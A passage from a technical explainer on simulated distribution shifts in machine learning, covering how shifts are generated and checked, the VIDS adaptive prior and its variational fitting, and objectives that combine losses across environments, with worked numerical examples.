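where $\mu$ is the mean, $a$ stretches the distribution and $s$ moves it. The difficulty is the label. Suppose a developer adds 40 to every heart rate and keeps the diagnoses. A healthy adult at 75 becomes a healthy adult at 115, and the model learns that 115 is harmless. In general the new relation is $p'(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x - s)$. That is right if a new monitor reads 40 beats too high, but wrong if the patients' hearts really beat faster.

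van Breugel and colleagues avoid this by moving only the distribution of the chosen feature. They draw new values for it and let a generative model fill in the other features and the outcome. On Adult, a dataset of US census records with income as the outcome, their estimates of accuracy under such shifts were off by 2.6 points on average. Moving the real records gave an error of 5.9 points, and resampling them to match the new distribution gave 15.9. Beyond the range of the data, however, the generator has to extrapolate just like the model under test.

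The harm from extrapolation depends on its direction. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) describes a toy problem where a straight line separates two classes and the synthetic training data is moved away from the real data. Moving the synthetic data across the line removed one class from training, and the error on real data soon rose to the level of guessing. When it was moved along the line, the typical error stayed well below that level even after the two datasets no longer overlapped, though results varied widely between runs.

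Noise, blur and rotation alter each input separately, for example as $x' = x + \sigma\varepsilon$ with random noise $\varepsilon$. Slightly blurring a photograph of a cat leaves its label correct, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. In tabular data, adding noise to patients' heart rates leaves their diagnoses correct but makes heart rate a weaker predictor of the diagnosis, so $p(y \mid x)$ changes. This hardly matters for photographs until the noise hides the object.

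Generative models can make changes that no simple formula describes. For *CNS-Bench* (2025), Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues trained small add-ons to an image generator, one for each combination of object class and shift. Each add-on changes the generator's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta + s\,\theta_{\text{add-on}}$. For a snow add-on, raising $s$ makes the snow heavier. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), Loiseau, Vu and colleagues use a map that marks which pixels of a real street scene are road, car or pedestrian. An image generator makes a new picture that follows this map, with "in fog" or "in night" in the prompt, so the map also supplies the new picture's labels.

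| Family | Inside the training support? | Label still correct? | What sets the severity | Real shift it could stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attribute or cluster | Yes | Yes | New share of each group | A clinic with more elderly patients |
| Exponential tilting | Yes | Yes | Size of $b$ | A population that slowly ages |
| Worst-case reweighting | Yes, with Kullback–Leibler divergence | Yes, but errors in the data gain weight | Radius $r$ | None in particular |
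| Moving or stretching | Often not | Only if the instrument changed, or if a model supplies new outcomes | $s$ and $a$ | A new monitor, younger patients |
| Noise, blur, rotation | Usually not | At mild intensity | Intensity | A cheaper sensor, a tilted camera |
| Generative edits | Usually not | Needs checking | Strength of the add-on, wording, number of edits | Snow, night, another country |

### Checking a simulated shift

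A simulated shift must first leave the labels correct. Dünkel and colleagues had people mark generated images that no longer showed the intended object, then tested automatic filters against those marks. A common filter, which compares each image with a text description, caught 90% of the bad images but also removed 36% of the good ones. Their own filter, which also compares the altered image with the original, caught 88% of the bad images and removed 12% of the good ones. The good images a filter rejects tend to be the hard ones, so losing them makes the shift look milder than it is. In a separate user study, about 1% of the images that passed the new filter did not show their class.

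A simulated image can have a correct label and still be implausible. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) uses a language model to add details to a caption, discards captions that a second language model scores as too surprising, generates an image, and checks with an object detector that the object is still there. Of the images that pass, the method keeps the one on which a weak classifier does worst, and it repeats the process up to three times. One resulting image shows a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup, surrounded by tiny planets. Accuracy fell by about 45% across the classifiers tested. Such images expose weaknesses, but they do not show how often a model will fail in use, and a model trained mostly on them could become too uncertain about ordinary images.

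If unlabelled inputs from the new population exist, a developer can train a classifier to tell them from the simulated ones. With equal numbers of both, the best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\,\lVert p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}} \rVert_1.$$

A distance of 0.2, the tolerance in the subsampling examples, corresponds to an accuracy of 55%. An accuracy of 100% means that the two distributions do not overlap.

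Modern image generators do badly on this test. Odunlami and colleagues had four of them recreate photographs of big cats and bears from captions, and a classifier separated real from generated images almost perfectly. To show how much a network's errors on the two kinds of image can then differ, they trained one on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. Its error was 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary training doesn't invert labels, and when they trained 90 ordinary architectures on generated images alone, the errors on generated and real images rose and fell together, with an $r^2$ of up to 0.92. A classifier can evidently pick up traces of the generator that matter little for recognising a bear, so a simulation that fails the test loses a guarantee but can still be useful. Passing the test doesn't prove that a simulation is sound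 either, because the classifier isn't given the outcomes.

The most direct way to check simulated shifts is to compare them with a shift that has already happened. A developer simulates shifts from one hospital's records, or one year's, and compares the resulting accuracy and calibration error with those at another hospital or in a later year. If the real figures fall outside the simulated range, the family of simulated shifts is too narrow. Dünkel and colleagues made a similar comparison between generated images and real photographs of bad weather. Accuracy on the generated images stayed around 95% up to a moderate shift strength and then fell, but even at the highest strength tested it was higher than on the real photographs. They suspect that the real photographs also differed in size, quality and noise. That is probably true, and real shifts tend to change several things at once.

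### Do simulated image shifts predict natural ones?

In 2020 the answer seemed to be mostly no. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 models under 213 test conditions. Better models tend to do better everywhere, so the team measured how far each model exceeded expectations:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\bigr).$$

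Here $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the shifted test that ordinary models reach for a given standard accuracy. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test score 70% on the shifted one, a model that scores 80% and 75% has an effective robustness $\rho$ of 5 points.

The natural shift was ImageNetV2, which reproduces the ImageNet benchmark's test set with new photographs. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness to ImageNetV2 ($r = 0.24$). For adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool a model, the correlation was $-0.05$. Only larger and more varied training data helped across several natural shifts, and it did not help in every case.

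Averaging over many corruptions may have hidden useful ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) describes a way to select sets of corruptions that predict natural robustness better than the standard collections do. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared artificial corruptions with real bad weather for models that label every pixel of a street scene. The correlation between average scores on the two was 0.759, but it depended heavily on the type of corruption:

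| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a simulation's name is a poor guide to which real shift it can represent. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, and a generally better model scores higher on both the artificial and real tests even if the artificial corruption resembles nothing in nature. Their correlations therefore do not refute Taori and colleagues.

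Loiseau and colleagues did include a comparison with unshifted images. They ran 40 such models on the original street scenes, on generated scenes, and on real scenes with the same kind of shift. At night, the generated scenes predicted real performance more than twice as well as the original scenes did, measured by correlation. For fog and for streets in India, which were closer to the training data, the two were about equally good. The choice of generator mattered too:

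| Correlation with real performance | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| SDXL, a larger version | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Loiseau and colleagues tested calibration as well as accuracy. They fitted temperature scaling on the generated scenes and measured calibration error on the real ones. Calibration improved for 72.5% of the models on Indian streets and for more than 90% in each of the other four conditions, although fitting on real shifted images worked better.

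Training on simulated shifts can also help when the simulation resembles the test. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for a model trained with heavy artificial image changes. Dünkel and colleagues gained more than 10% on the same collection by training on their generated images, but they had modelled eight of their 14 shifts on it, so the test shift was largely foreseen.

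### When the outcomes change too

Photographs are a favourable case, because a picture usually contains everything needed to name the object. A table rarely contains everything that determines income or disease. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues examined how often this matters, using census and traffic data. To separate the causes of a drop in accuracy, they gave more weight to the kinds of record that both places share,

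$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the input distributions of the two places. On this common ground the inputs are the same, so any remaining difference in error must come from $p(y \mid x)$.

| Shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to $p(y \mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
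| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last row is a covariate shift that the team created by reversing an 80/20 split between two age groups. In 87% of the 169 pairs of places or years with a drop of more than 8 points, changes in $p(y \mid x)$ accounted for over half of the drop (the paper's introduction gives 80%). The count excludes shifts that caused smaller drops, which may include many mild covariate shifts. In a later, extended version of the study, Wang and colleagues again found that changes in $p(y \mid x)$ were the most common kind, and *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* reports the same for 7,650 pairs from three tabular datasets.

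Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute this to hidden confounders, unrecorded factors that influence both the inputs and the outcome. If $u$ is such a factor, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_u p(y \mid x, u)\,p(u \mid x).$$

Suppose nobody recorded whether patients smoke, and that among patients with the same recorded measurements, smokers have a 30% risk of heart disease and nonsmokers 10%. If 20% of these patients smoke, their average risk is 14%. In a town where 60% smoke, it is 22%. Reweighting the recorded measurements cannot turn 14% into 22%, so a model trained on shifts simulated this way will make wrong predictions with high confidence. The remedy is to record smoking, or something that indicates it. In Reddy and colleagues' experiments, such proxies improved predictions in new environments.

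Where the relation does hold, simulation can work well on tabular data. The 3S method of van Breugel and colleagues trains a generator on existing test data, draws some features from their distribution in the new population, and generates the rest. They used it to predict how accurate models trained on US cancer records would be on British ones, given only the British distribution of some features. The predicted accuracy was off by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.258 when assuming the US accuracy and 0.201 to 0.249 for three methods that had access to all the British inputs. 3S can also train several generators and use their disagreement to put an interval around the estimate. In tests on small subgroups, these intervals were narrower than bootstrap intervals and contained the true accuracy more often.

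3S assumes that the generated features and outcomes depend on the chosen features in the same way in both countries. This assumption evidently held well enough for these cancer records, but it would fail for incomes in California and Puerto Rico. Researchers can distinguish the two cases with a small labelled sample from the new population, and Liu and colleagues found that even a little of this data helped considerably.

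## A posterior that depends on the test input

Simulated shifts are useful only if some part of the model can respond to them. In VIDS, this part is a network that takes the new patient's measurements as input and outputs a distribution over parameters, so a newborn can get a different posterior from a forty-year-old. Slavutsky and Blei first define by formula what the posterior for a given patient should be, then train the network to approximate it.

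### The adaptive prior

An ordinary prior $p(\theta)$ is the same for every patient. VIDS replaces it with an adaptive prior $p(\theta \mid x_{1:N}, x^*)$, which depends on the inputs of the $N$ training records and on the new input $x^*$. The posterior then depends on $x^*$ too:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid x^*, \mathcal{D})\; d\theta.$$

An energy function, which gives every parameter value a score, defines the prior:

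$$E(\theta) = \int \log \Bigl[\, p(y \mid x^*, \theta) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x_i, \theta) \Bigr]\, dy, \qquad p(\theta \mid x_{1:N}, x^*) = \frac{e^{E(\theta)}}{Z}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The integral runs over all possible outcomes, so the prior uses no labels. For a yes-or-no outcome it is a sum of two terms. If $\theta$ gives training patient $i$ the probability $p_i$ of disease, and the new patient $p^*$, then

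$$p(\theta \mid x_{1:N}, x^*) \;\propto\; p^*(1-p^*) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i).$$

This is the probability of an imaginary dataset that contains every patient twice, once with the disease and once without. It favours parameters that are undecided:

| Probability $p^*$ under $\theta$ | $p^*(1-p^*)$ | Weight relative to an undecided $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1/2.8 |
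| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1/25 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1/250 |

The penalty grows quickly with the number of classes, because the energy sums the log probabilities of all of them. With ten classes, parameters that give one class 99% probability and divide the rest evenly get about $4 \times 10^{16}$ times less weight than parameters that give every class equal probability.

For a numerical outcome, Slavutsky and Blei sample values from a fixed range and score each under a normal distribution with variance 1 around the model's prediction. The score is highest when the prediction lies in the middle of the range, so the prior pulls predictions towards the middle. This expresses doubt less clearly than pulling a probability towards 50%, because a mid-range prediction, such as a medium blood pressure, doesn't in itself indicate uncertainty.

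### A child in a clinic for adults

Slavutsky and Blei illustrate the prior with a logistic regression on two features. The second feature equals ½ for every training patient but varies when the model is used. The training data therefore determine $\beta_0 + \beta_2/2$ (the paper mistakenly writes $\beta_0 + \beta_2$) but not $\beta_0$ and $\beta_2$ separately.

The earlier version with a flag, 0 for adults and 1 for children, is easier to calculate. An adult with a certain test result has a logit of 2.2, or a probability of 0.90. A child with the same result has a logit of $2.2 + \beta_2$, and neither the adults' outcomes nor their terms in the prior depend on $\beta_2$. Only the child's own term does. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, it is

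$$\sigma(2.2 + \beta_2)\,\bigl[1 - \sigma(2.2 + \beta_2)\bigr].$$

This is the density of the logistic distribution as a function of the logit, so every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely for the child. The predictions for adults do not change.

| Prior on $\beta_2$ | Average prediction for the child | Central 68% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
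| Fixed, standard deviation 3 | 0.74 | 0.31 to 0.99 |
| Adaptive | 0.50 | 0.16 to 0.84 |

The adaptive prior gives the cautious answer, and nobody had to choose a width for $\beta_2$.

Fischer and Özkan Elsen describe the posterior as widening for unfamiliar inputs, which is true only in comparison with a narrow fixed prior. Before the child arrives, $\beta_2$ could take any value. Afterwards it has a standard deviation of 1.8 around $-2.2$, and Slavutsky and Blei's appendix likewise describes the prior as concentrating. The new term moves the parameters towards an uncertain prediction.

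This affects the split between noise and lack of data. The factor $p^*(1-p^*)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so the prior favours parameters that predict a lot of noise for the child. Of the total variance of 0.25, two thirds counts as noise and one third as disagreement between parameter values, even though the real problem is a lack of children's records. A clinic that used the split to decide where to collect data would underestimate the benefit of collecting more of these records.

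The exact formula also responds too strongly to tiny shifts. In the version where the constant feature equals ½, a patient whose value is 0.51 gets the same even spread of probabilities as one whose value is 1.5. Slavutsky and Blei show that mild shifts barely change the prior on the coefficients, but if $\beta_2$ can be arbitrarily large, even a barely changed prior allows any prediction. Multiplying by an ordinary prior that makes huge coefficients unlikely would solve this.

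### Fitting the posterior

The posterior is the prior times the likelihood (the probability of the observed outcomes given $\theta$), divided by the evidence, which is the average likelihood over all parameter values, weighted by the prior. For a network with many parameters, that average is too hard to compute.

Variational inference avoids it by choosing a simple distribution $q$ that is as close to the posterior as possible. VIDS uses an independent normal distribution for each parameter, so $q$ is just a list of means and variances. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between distributions over parameters:

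$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log q(\theta) - \log p(\theta)\bigr].$$

Taking $p$ to be the posterior would require the evidence again, but rearranging the terms gives

$$\log(\text{evidence}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log p(y_{1:N} \mid x_{1:N}, \theta)\bigr] - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior})}_{\text{ELBO}} \;+\; \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{posterior}).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so changing $q$ to raise the ELBO lowers the last term by the same amount and brings $q$ closer to the posterior. Because the last term is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound.

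Suppose there are only two possible parameter values, equally likely beforehand, and the observed outcomes have probability 0.08 under the first and 0.02 under the second. The evidence is then 0.05, with a logarithm of $-2.996$, and the true posterior is 80% for the first value and 20% for the second.

| $q$ | Fit to the outcomes | KL to the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | −3.219 | 0 | −3.219 |
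| 80% / 20% | −2.803 | 0.193 | −2.996 |
| 100% / 0% | −2.526 | 0.693 | −3.219 |

The last row has the best fit but is too far from the prior. The ELBO is highest at the true posterior, where it equals the log evidence. The constant $Z$ in the adaptive prior only shifts the ELBO by a fixed amount for each patient, so VIDS never has to compute $Z$.

At full strength, the adaptive prior would make VIDS far too underconfident about ordinary patients. The imaginary dataset contains every training patient once with the disease and once without it, and the real record adds each patient's actual outcome. Even a group of adults who all have the disease would therefore have two cases with it for every one without, so the best-fitting probability of disease is only 2/3. With ten classes, the probability of the correct class would be 2/11.

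In their experiments, Slavutsky and Blei multiply the KL term by a weight $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.01, although the published objective omits this weight. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the best-fitting probability for the same group is 0.995. But if both terms sum over the same records, as they do in the formulas, the weight is equivalent to counting every training outcome $1/\lambda$ times. The posterior then becomes 10 to 32 times narrower than the data justify wherever the data constrain it. The coefficient $\beta_2$ in the clinic example keeps its full spread, because no training outcome depends on it.

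The counts also show when a single test input can matter beside $N$ training records. Suppose the new patient is an adult just like 60 others in the records, of whom 54 have the disease. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the new patient's term changes the predicted probability by less than 0.0001. The term has a large influence only where the records provide no information, as with the child, and this is desirable.

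### From measurements to a prediction

Computing a separate posterior for every patient would be slow, so Slavutsky and Blei train an inference network that outputs it directly:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled records and freeze everything except its last layer. The frozen part, called the embedding, turns a patient's measurements into a list of $k$ features.
2. Average the embeddings of all training inputs to get a summary of the training set, also of length $k$.
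3. Feed the summary and the new patient's embedding, $2k$ numbers in all, into the inference network. It outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each parameter of the last layer.
4. Draw several sets of parameters, make a prediction with each, and average the predictions.

Restricting the posterior to the last layer reduces how many numbers the inference network has to output. In the face experiments this network has five layers, which narrow from 512 numbers to 32, enough for 16 means and 16 standard deviations. Networks of the type Fischer and Özkan Elsen use to outline the heart have 10 to 100 million parameters, but with $D$ features per pixel, the last layer has only $2D + 2$.

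To train the inference network, Slavutsky and Blei draw one set of parameters for each test patient in a simulated environment and compute the ELBO with the outcomes on the environment's training side. They use the reparametrisation trick, writing the draw as $\theta = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. Because $\theta$ then varies smoothly with $\mu$ and $\sigma$, they can calculate how to adjust the network to raise the ELBO.

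Suppose three draws for a new patient give probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.25. The prediction is their average, 0.60. Its variance of 0.24 consists of 0.158 from noise and 0.082 from the differences between the draws.

The summary of the training set is crude. A clinic where everyone is 40 and one where half the patients are 20 and half are 60 have the same average age, but only the second has data on 60-year-olds. The embedding's features can capture some of this difference, and Fischer and Özkan Elsen add each feature's standard deviation to the summary. But the network has little chance to learn how to use the summary, because it barely varies during training. When 500 patients are drawn with replacement from 500 records, a feature's average varies by only about 4% of the feature's standard deviation.

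Independent normal distributions are another simplification. In the version of the example where the constant feature equals ½, they cannot represent that a higher $\beta_2$ requires a lower $\beta_0$. Suppose the records determine $\beta_0 + \beta_2/2$ to within 0.1, and the new patient's second feature is 1.5. The standard deviation of $\beta_2$ is 1.8 in the exact posterior but only about 0.2 in the best independent approximation. The average prediction is still 50%, so the doctor would still get a warning. But nearly all draws are close to 50%, so almost all of the uncertainty would be mistaken for noise.

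The frozen embedding is a more serious limitation. The ordinary network was trained on the same records that later serve as simulated test patients, so it has already fitted their outcomes, whereas real children would be new to it. If the embedding gives an infant the same features as a small adult, every later step treats the two alike, and the posterior cannot reflect that the infant is unfamiliar. Training the embedding on one half of the records and drawing the simulated test patients from the other would make the simulation more realistic but would weaken the embedding.

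In the clinic example, the inference network would also never be trained on an input with the flag set to 1, which is the case where the prior calls for 50%. Its output for a real child would therefore be an extrapolation, and might not resemble the posterior that the formula defines.

### Which outcomes the objective uses

The general recipe for training on simulated shifts compares the predictions in each simulated test set with the known answers, but the published VIDS objective does not. Its likelihood term contains only outcomes from the training side of each environment, and the prior averages over all possible outcomes of the test patient. The algorithm draws a labelled test side and computes the model's probabilities for it, but no formula uses those labels. It is unclear from the batch sizes whether the implementation uses them. For the distorted photographs, the batch size is 5,020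 (5,000 training images plus 20 test images), which would be the same whether or not the test labels are used.

If the implementation follows the published objective, training doesn't check whether VIDS's uncertainty is warranted. Suppose the ordinary network is correct for three quarters of small patients but has a confidence of 0.90. Training it with a score on simulated test patients whose outcomes were new to it would move its confidence towards 0.75. The prior instead moves it towards 0.50, and does so just as strongly for patients about whom the network is always right. The amount of uncertainty then comes mostly from the formula and from $\lambda$, which Slavutsky and Blei chose for the best accuracy or prediction error on one set of simulated environments.

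The heart-ultrasound version is ambiguous in another way, because its energy contains a label map $y^*$ for the test image but no sum over possible labels. If $y^*$ is the true outline, the term favors parameters that label the test image correctly rather than parameters that give uncertain predictions.

The basic algorithm in VIDS, before Slavutsky and Blei add simulated environments, works with any set of unlabelled test inputs, so a clinic that has measurements from children but no diagnoses could train the inference network on them directly. It could also skip the network and maximise the ELBO for one child. Either approach would remove the need to extrapolate from adults, but an embedding that confuses infants with small adults would still be a problem.

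### Should inputs change beliefs about the outcome?

The adaptive prior conflicts with a common assumption about cause and effect. If measurements such as age and build influence the risk of disease, the assumption is that the process determining who comes to the clinic is separate from the process by which those factors lead to disease. Opening a children's ward changes who comes to the clinic, but not how age and build affect the risk. A new patient's measurements, without a diagnosis, should then provide no information about $p(y \mid x)$, so they should not change the distribution over $\theta$. The argument is weaker where the disease causes the measurements. If heart disease raises the heart rate, two clusters of heart rates may well correspond to sick and healthy patients, and unlabelled records can help locate those clusters.

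The clinic example shows why the adaptive prior doesn't work as a belief about the world. Suppose one child has a test result that means 90% for an adult, and another has a result that means 10%. VIDS forms a separate posterior for each. For the first child, $\beta_2$ is centred on $-2.2$, as if childhood lowered the risk. For the second, it is centred on $+2.2$, as if childhood raised it. Both predictions are therefore 50%. If both children enter the prior together, $\beta_2$ is centred on zero, and their predictions become about 83% and 17%. But $\beta_2$ is a single number, and it cannot depend on which patients the doctor asks about. The adaptive prior makes more sense as a cautious rule that predicts 50% when the records contain no information about a patient.

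One reply to the objection is to state openly what links the inputs to the parameters. Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, begin with the same problem. In the standard model, the parameters $\theta$ of the classifier and the parameters $\phi$ of the input distribution are independent, so unlabelled inputs have no effect on $\theta$. Zhou and Levine add the assumption that test inputs have clear labels. Someone who builds a classifier for cars and bicycles will mostly show it pictures of one or the other, even after a change of camera. In the simplest form, their prior is

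$$p(\theta \mid \phi) \propto \mu(\theta)\, \exp\bigl(-\alpha H_{\theta,\phi}(Y \mid X)\bigr),$$

where $\mu(\theta)$ is an ordinary prior, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the assumption, and $H$ is the average entropy of the predicted labels, which is low when predictions are confident.

This is the opposite of VIDS. For one test input with two possible labels and $\alpha = 1$, parameters that give one label 99% probability get 1.9 times as much weight as parameters that give each label 50%, while VIDS gives them 1/25 as much. Zhou and Levine recover uncertainty by averaging over an ensemble of networks, whose predictions may each be confident but disagree. They adapt every network to a batch of unlabelled test images, with an extra term that keeps it close to what it learned in training. Without that term, adapting the whole network left accuracy near zero on many types of distortion.

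They tested the method, called BACS, on CIFAR-10 photographs with the strongest distortions:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One network, not adapted | 59.9% | 0.249 |
| Ten networks, not adapted | 61.7% | 0.168 |
| One network, BACS | 84.8% | 0.112 |
| Ten networks, normalisation only | 86.0% | 0.032 |
| Ten networks, BACS | 87.8% | 0.030 |

"Normalisation only" means recomputing the averages that a network uses to scale its internal values from the test images. That step and the ensemble account for most of the improvement, so the assumption about clear labels added little here. On distorted ImageNet photographs, BACS raised accuracy from the unadapted ensemble's 46% to 63%, but ECE rose slightly, from 0.073 to 0.083.

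The assumption that labels are clear suits photographs better than patients, whose outcomes are often noisy. For a clinic, VIDS makes the safer error. But unlabelled inputs are compatible with both priors, so we cannot use them to tell which is right.

Many competing methods assign more uncertainty to inputs farther from the training data. Slavutsky and Blei defend their approach by arguing that distance is a poor guide to error. In a logistic regression with one feature, if the training data lie close to the boundary between the classes, the model can locate the boundary and also predicts well on unfamiliar inputs far from it. If the training data lie only at the two extremes, the boundary could be anywhere in between, so predictions for unfamiliar inputs in the middle are unreliable.

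This is a good argument against relying on distance alone. It doesn't establish a need for the adaptive prior, because an ordinary Bayesian logistic regression also distinguishes the two cases. When the training data lie at the extremes, many boundaries fit them equally well and give different predictions in the middle. Slavutsky and Blei also claim that VIDS learns from data how shifts affect predictive performance, but the published objective only partly supports this. The training outcomes determine which parameters remain plausible, and thus where the model can make uncertain predictions and still fit the records. Learning how often its predictions are wrong under a shift would also require the outcomes of the simulated test patients.

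## Training across environments

Scoring the predictions in each simulated test set against the known outcomes gives each environment $e$ a loss $L_e$. This could be the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), where the NLL of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. Training minimises a single number, so the developer has to combine these losses. The choice of method determines how much a rare, badly predicted environment counts.

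### Average, spread and worst case

Let $\bar L$ be the average loss over $E$ environments and $\tau$ the weight of a penalty. $C_e$ measures miscalibration in environment $e$, and $A_e$ measures how well the model ranks cases there.

| Objective | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|
| Plain average | $\bar L$ |
| Variance penalty | $\bar L + \tau\,\text{Var}(L_1, \dots, L_E)$ |
| Worst environment | $\max_e L_e$ |
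| Calibration penalty | $\bar L + \tau \sum_e C_e$ |
| Ranking penalty | $\bar L + \tau\,\text{Var}(A_1, \dots, A_E)$ |

Krueger and colleagues proposed the variance penalty in 2021 as V-REx. As Slavutsky and Benjamini explain, the idea is that a model with similar losses in all training environments should be less sensitive to many kinds of shift.

Three invented models show how the first three objectives differ:

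| Model | Losses in three environments | Average | Worst | Average + 10 Var | Average + 100 Var |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.30, 0.70 | **0.40** | 0.70 | 0.87 | 5.07 |
| B | 0.36, 0.42, 0.54 | 0.44 | **0.54** | **0.50** | 1.00 |
| C | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | **0.58** |

A scores best on the plain average, despite doing poorly in the third environment. B scores best under the worst-case objective and under a moderate variance penalty. C scores best under a heavy variance penalty, although it is worse than B in every environment.

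The reason is visible in how strongly each environment pulls on the model. With the variance penalty, an environment's influence on a training step is proportional to

$$1 + 2\tau\,(L_e - \bar L).$$

For model A and $\tau = 1$, the three environments get weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6. With $\tau = 10$, the weights are −3, −1 and 7, so the training objective favors worse performance in the two easy environments.

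### The sign of the penalty in VIDS

VIDS maximises its objective, the ELBO, so it should subtract the variance. In the preprint, Slavutsky and Blei add it:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathcal{L}^{(\ell)} + \tau\,\text{Var}\bigl(\mathcal{L}^{(1)}, \dots, \mathcal{L}^{(L)}\bigr).$$

Taken literally, the plus sign rewards differences between environments. For model A and $\tau = 1$, with the average in place of the sum, the weights become 1.4, 1.2 and 0.4, and the environment with the worst predictions gets the smallest weight. Fischer and Özkan Elsen correctly subtract the variance in VIDS-Seg. The plus sign is probably a slip, since Slavutsky and Benjamini had earlier used one correctly in an objective they minimised. The pseudocode in the VIDS preprint has no variance term.

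How much the sign matters depends on whether the code adds up the losses or averages them. VIDS uses $\tau = 0.001$ in every experiment. In the experiment on distorted photographs, the formula adds up losses over 5,000 training images for each of 20 test images. If the losses of single images have a standard deviation of 1, chance alone moves an environment's total by about $20\sqrt{5{,}000} \approx 1{,}400$. With ten environments, an environment that is this much worse than average gets a weight of 1.28 with the correct sign and 0.72 with the wrong one. If the code averages the losses instead, the weight changes by less than 0.01%, so the sign hardly matters.

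### Equal calibration instead of equal loss

Equal losses can be the wrong aim even when the penalty works as intended. Suppose average-sized patients have a 10% risk of disease and small patients a 50% risk. A model that predicts these risks exactly has an expected NLL of 0.33 on the first group and 0.69 on the second, because outcomes in the second group are harder to predict. Its loss is therefore 0.36 in an environment with 10% small patients and 0.66 in one with 90%. The variance penalty penalises this difference even though the predictions are correct, and the easiest way to remove the difference is to predict worse for average-sized patients. The same objection applies to a version by Henzi and colleagues that penalises the variance of a scoring rule for probabilistic predictions, mentioned in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025).

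A calibration penalty avoids this problem, since a model that knows the true risks is calibrated in both environments. The version by Wald and colleagues (2021), as Slavutsky and Benjamini present it, is

$$C_e = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i,j} (b_i - s_i)(b_j - s_j)\,K(s_i, s_j).$$

Here $m$ is the number of cases in the environment, $s_i$ is the confidence of prediction $i$, and $b_i$ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not. The kernel $K$ is large when two confidences are similar. If $K$ were 1 for equal confidences and 0 otherwise, $C_e$ would be the result of multiplying each calibration gap by its share of patients, squaring each product, and adding the squares. For the clinic in the opening example, $C_e$ would then be 0 for adults and $(0.6 \times 0.15)^2 + (0.4 \times 0.10)^2 = 0.0097$ for children.

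Small environments distort this measure because the terms with $i = j$ are never negative, so even a calibrated model receives a penalty. With 20 patients at a confidence of 0.90, this penalty averages $0.09/20 = 0.0045$, about the same as the penalty for a real gap of 7 points in a very large environment.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a closely related method, looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. Its practical form multiplies the network's output by a number $w$ and adds a penalty for any environment where moving $w$ away from 1 would reduce the loss. If the outputs are logits, changing $w$ is the same as temperature scaling, so the penalty is smallest when no slight change in temperature would reduce the loss in any environment.

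### Equal ranking: VarAUC

Slavutsky and Benjamini had a different reason to avoid comparing losses. Their loss depends on the distance between the two pictures in a pair. Suppose two pairs of the same person have distances of 0.1 and 0.3, and two pairs of different people have distances of 0.2 and 0.8. The same-person pair has the smaller distance in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. If training moves the last distance from 0.8 to 0.95, that pair's loss falls from 0.04 to 0.0025 (with a margin of 1), but the AUC stays the same. Random samples contain many such easy pairs, so differences in loss may be a poor measure of differences in performance.

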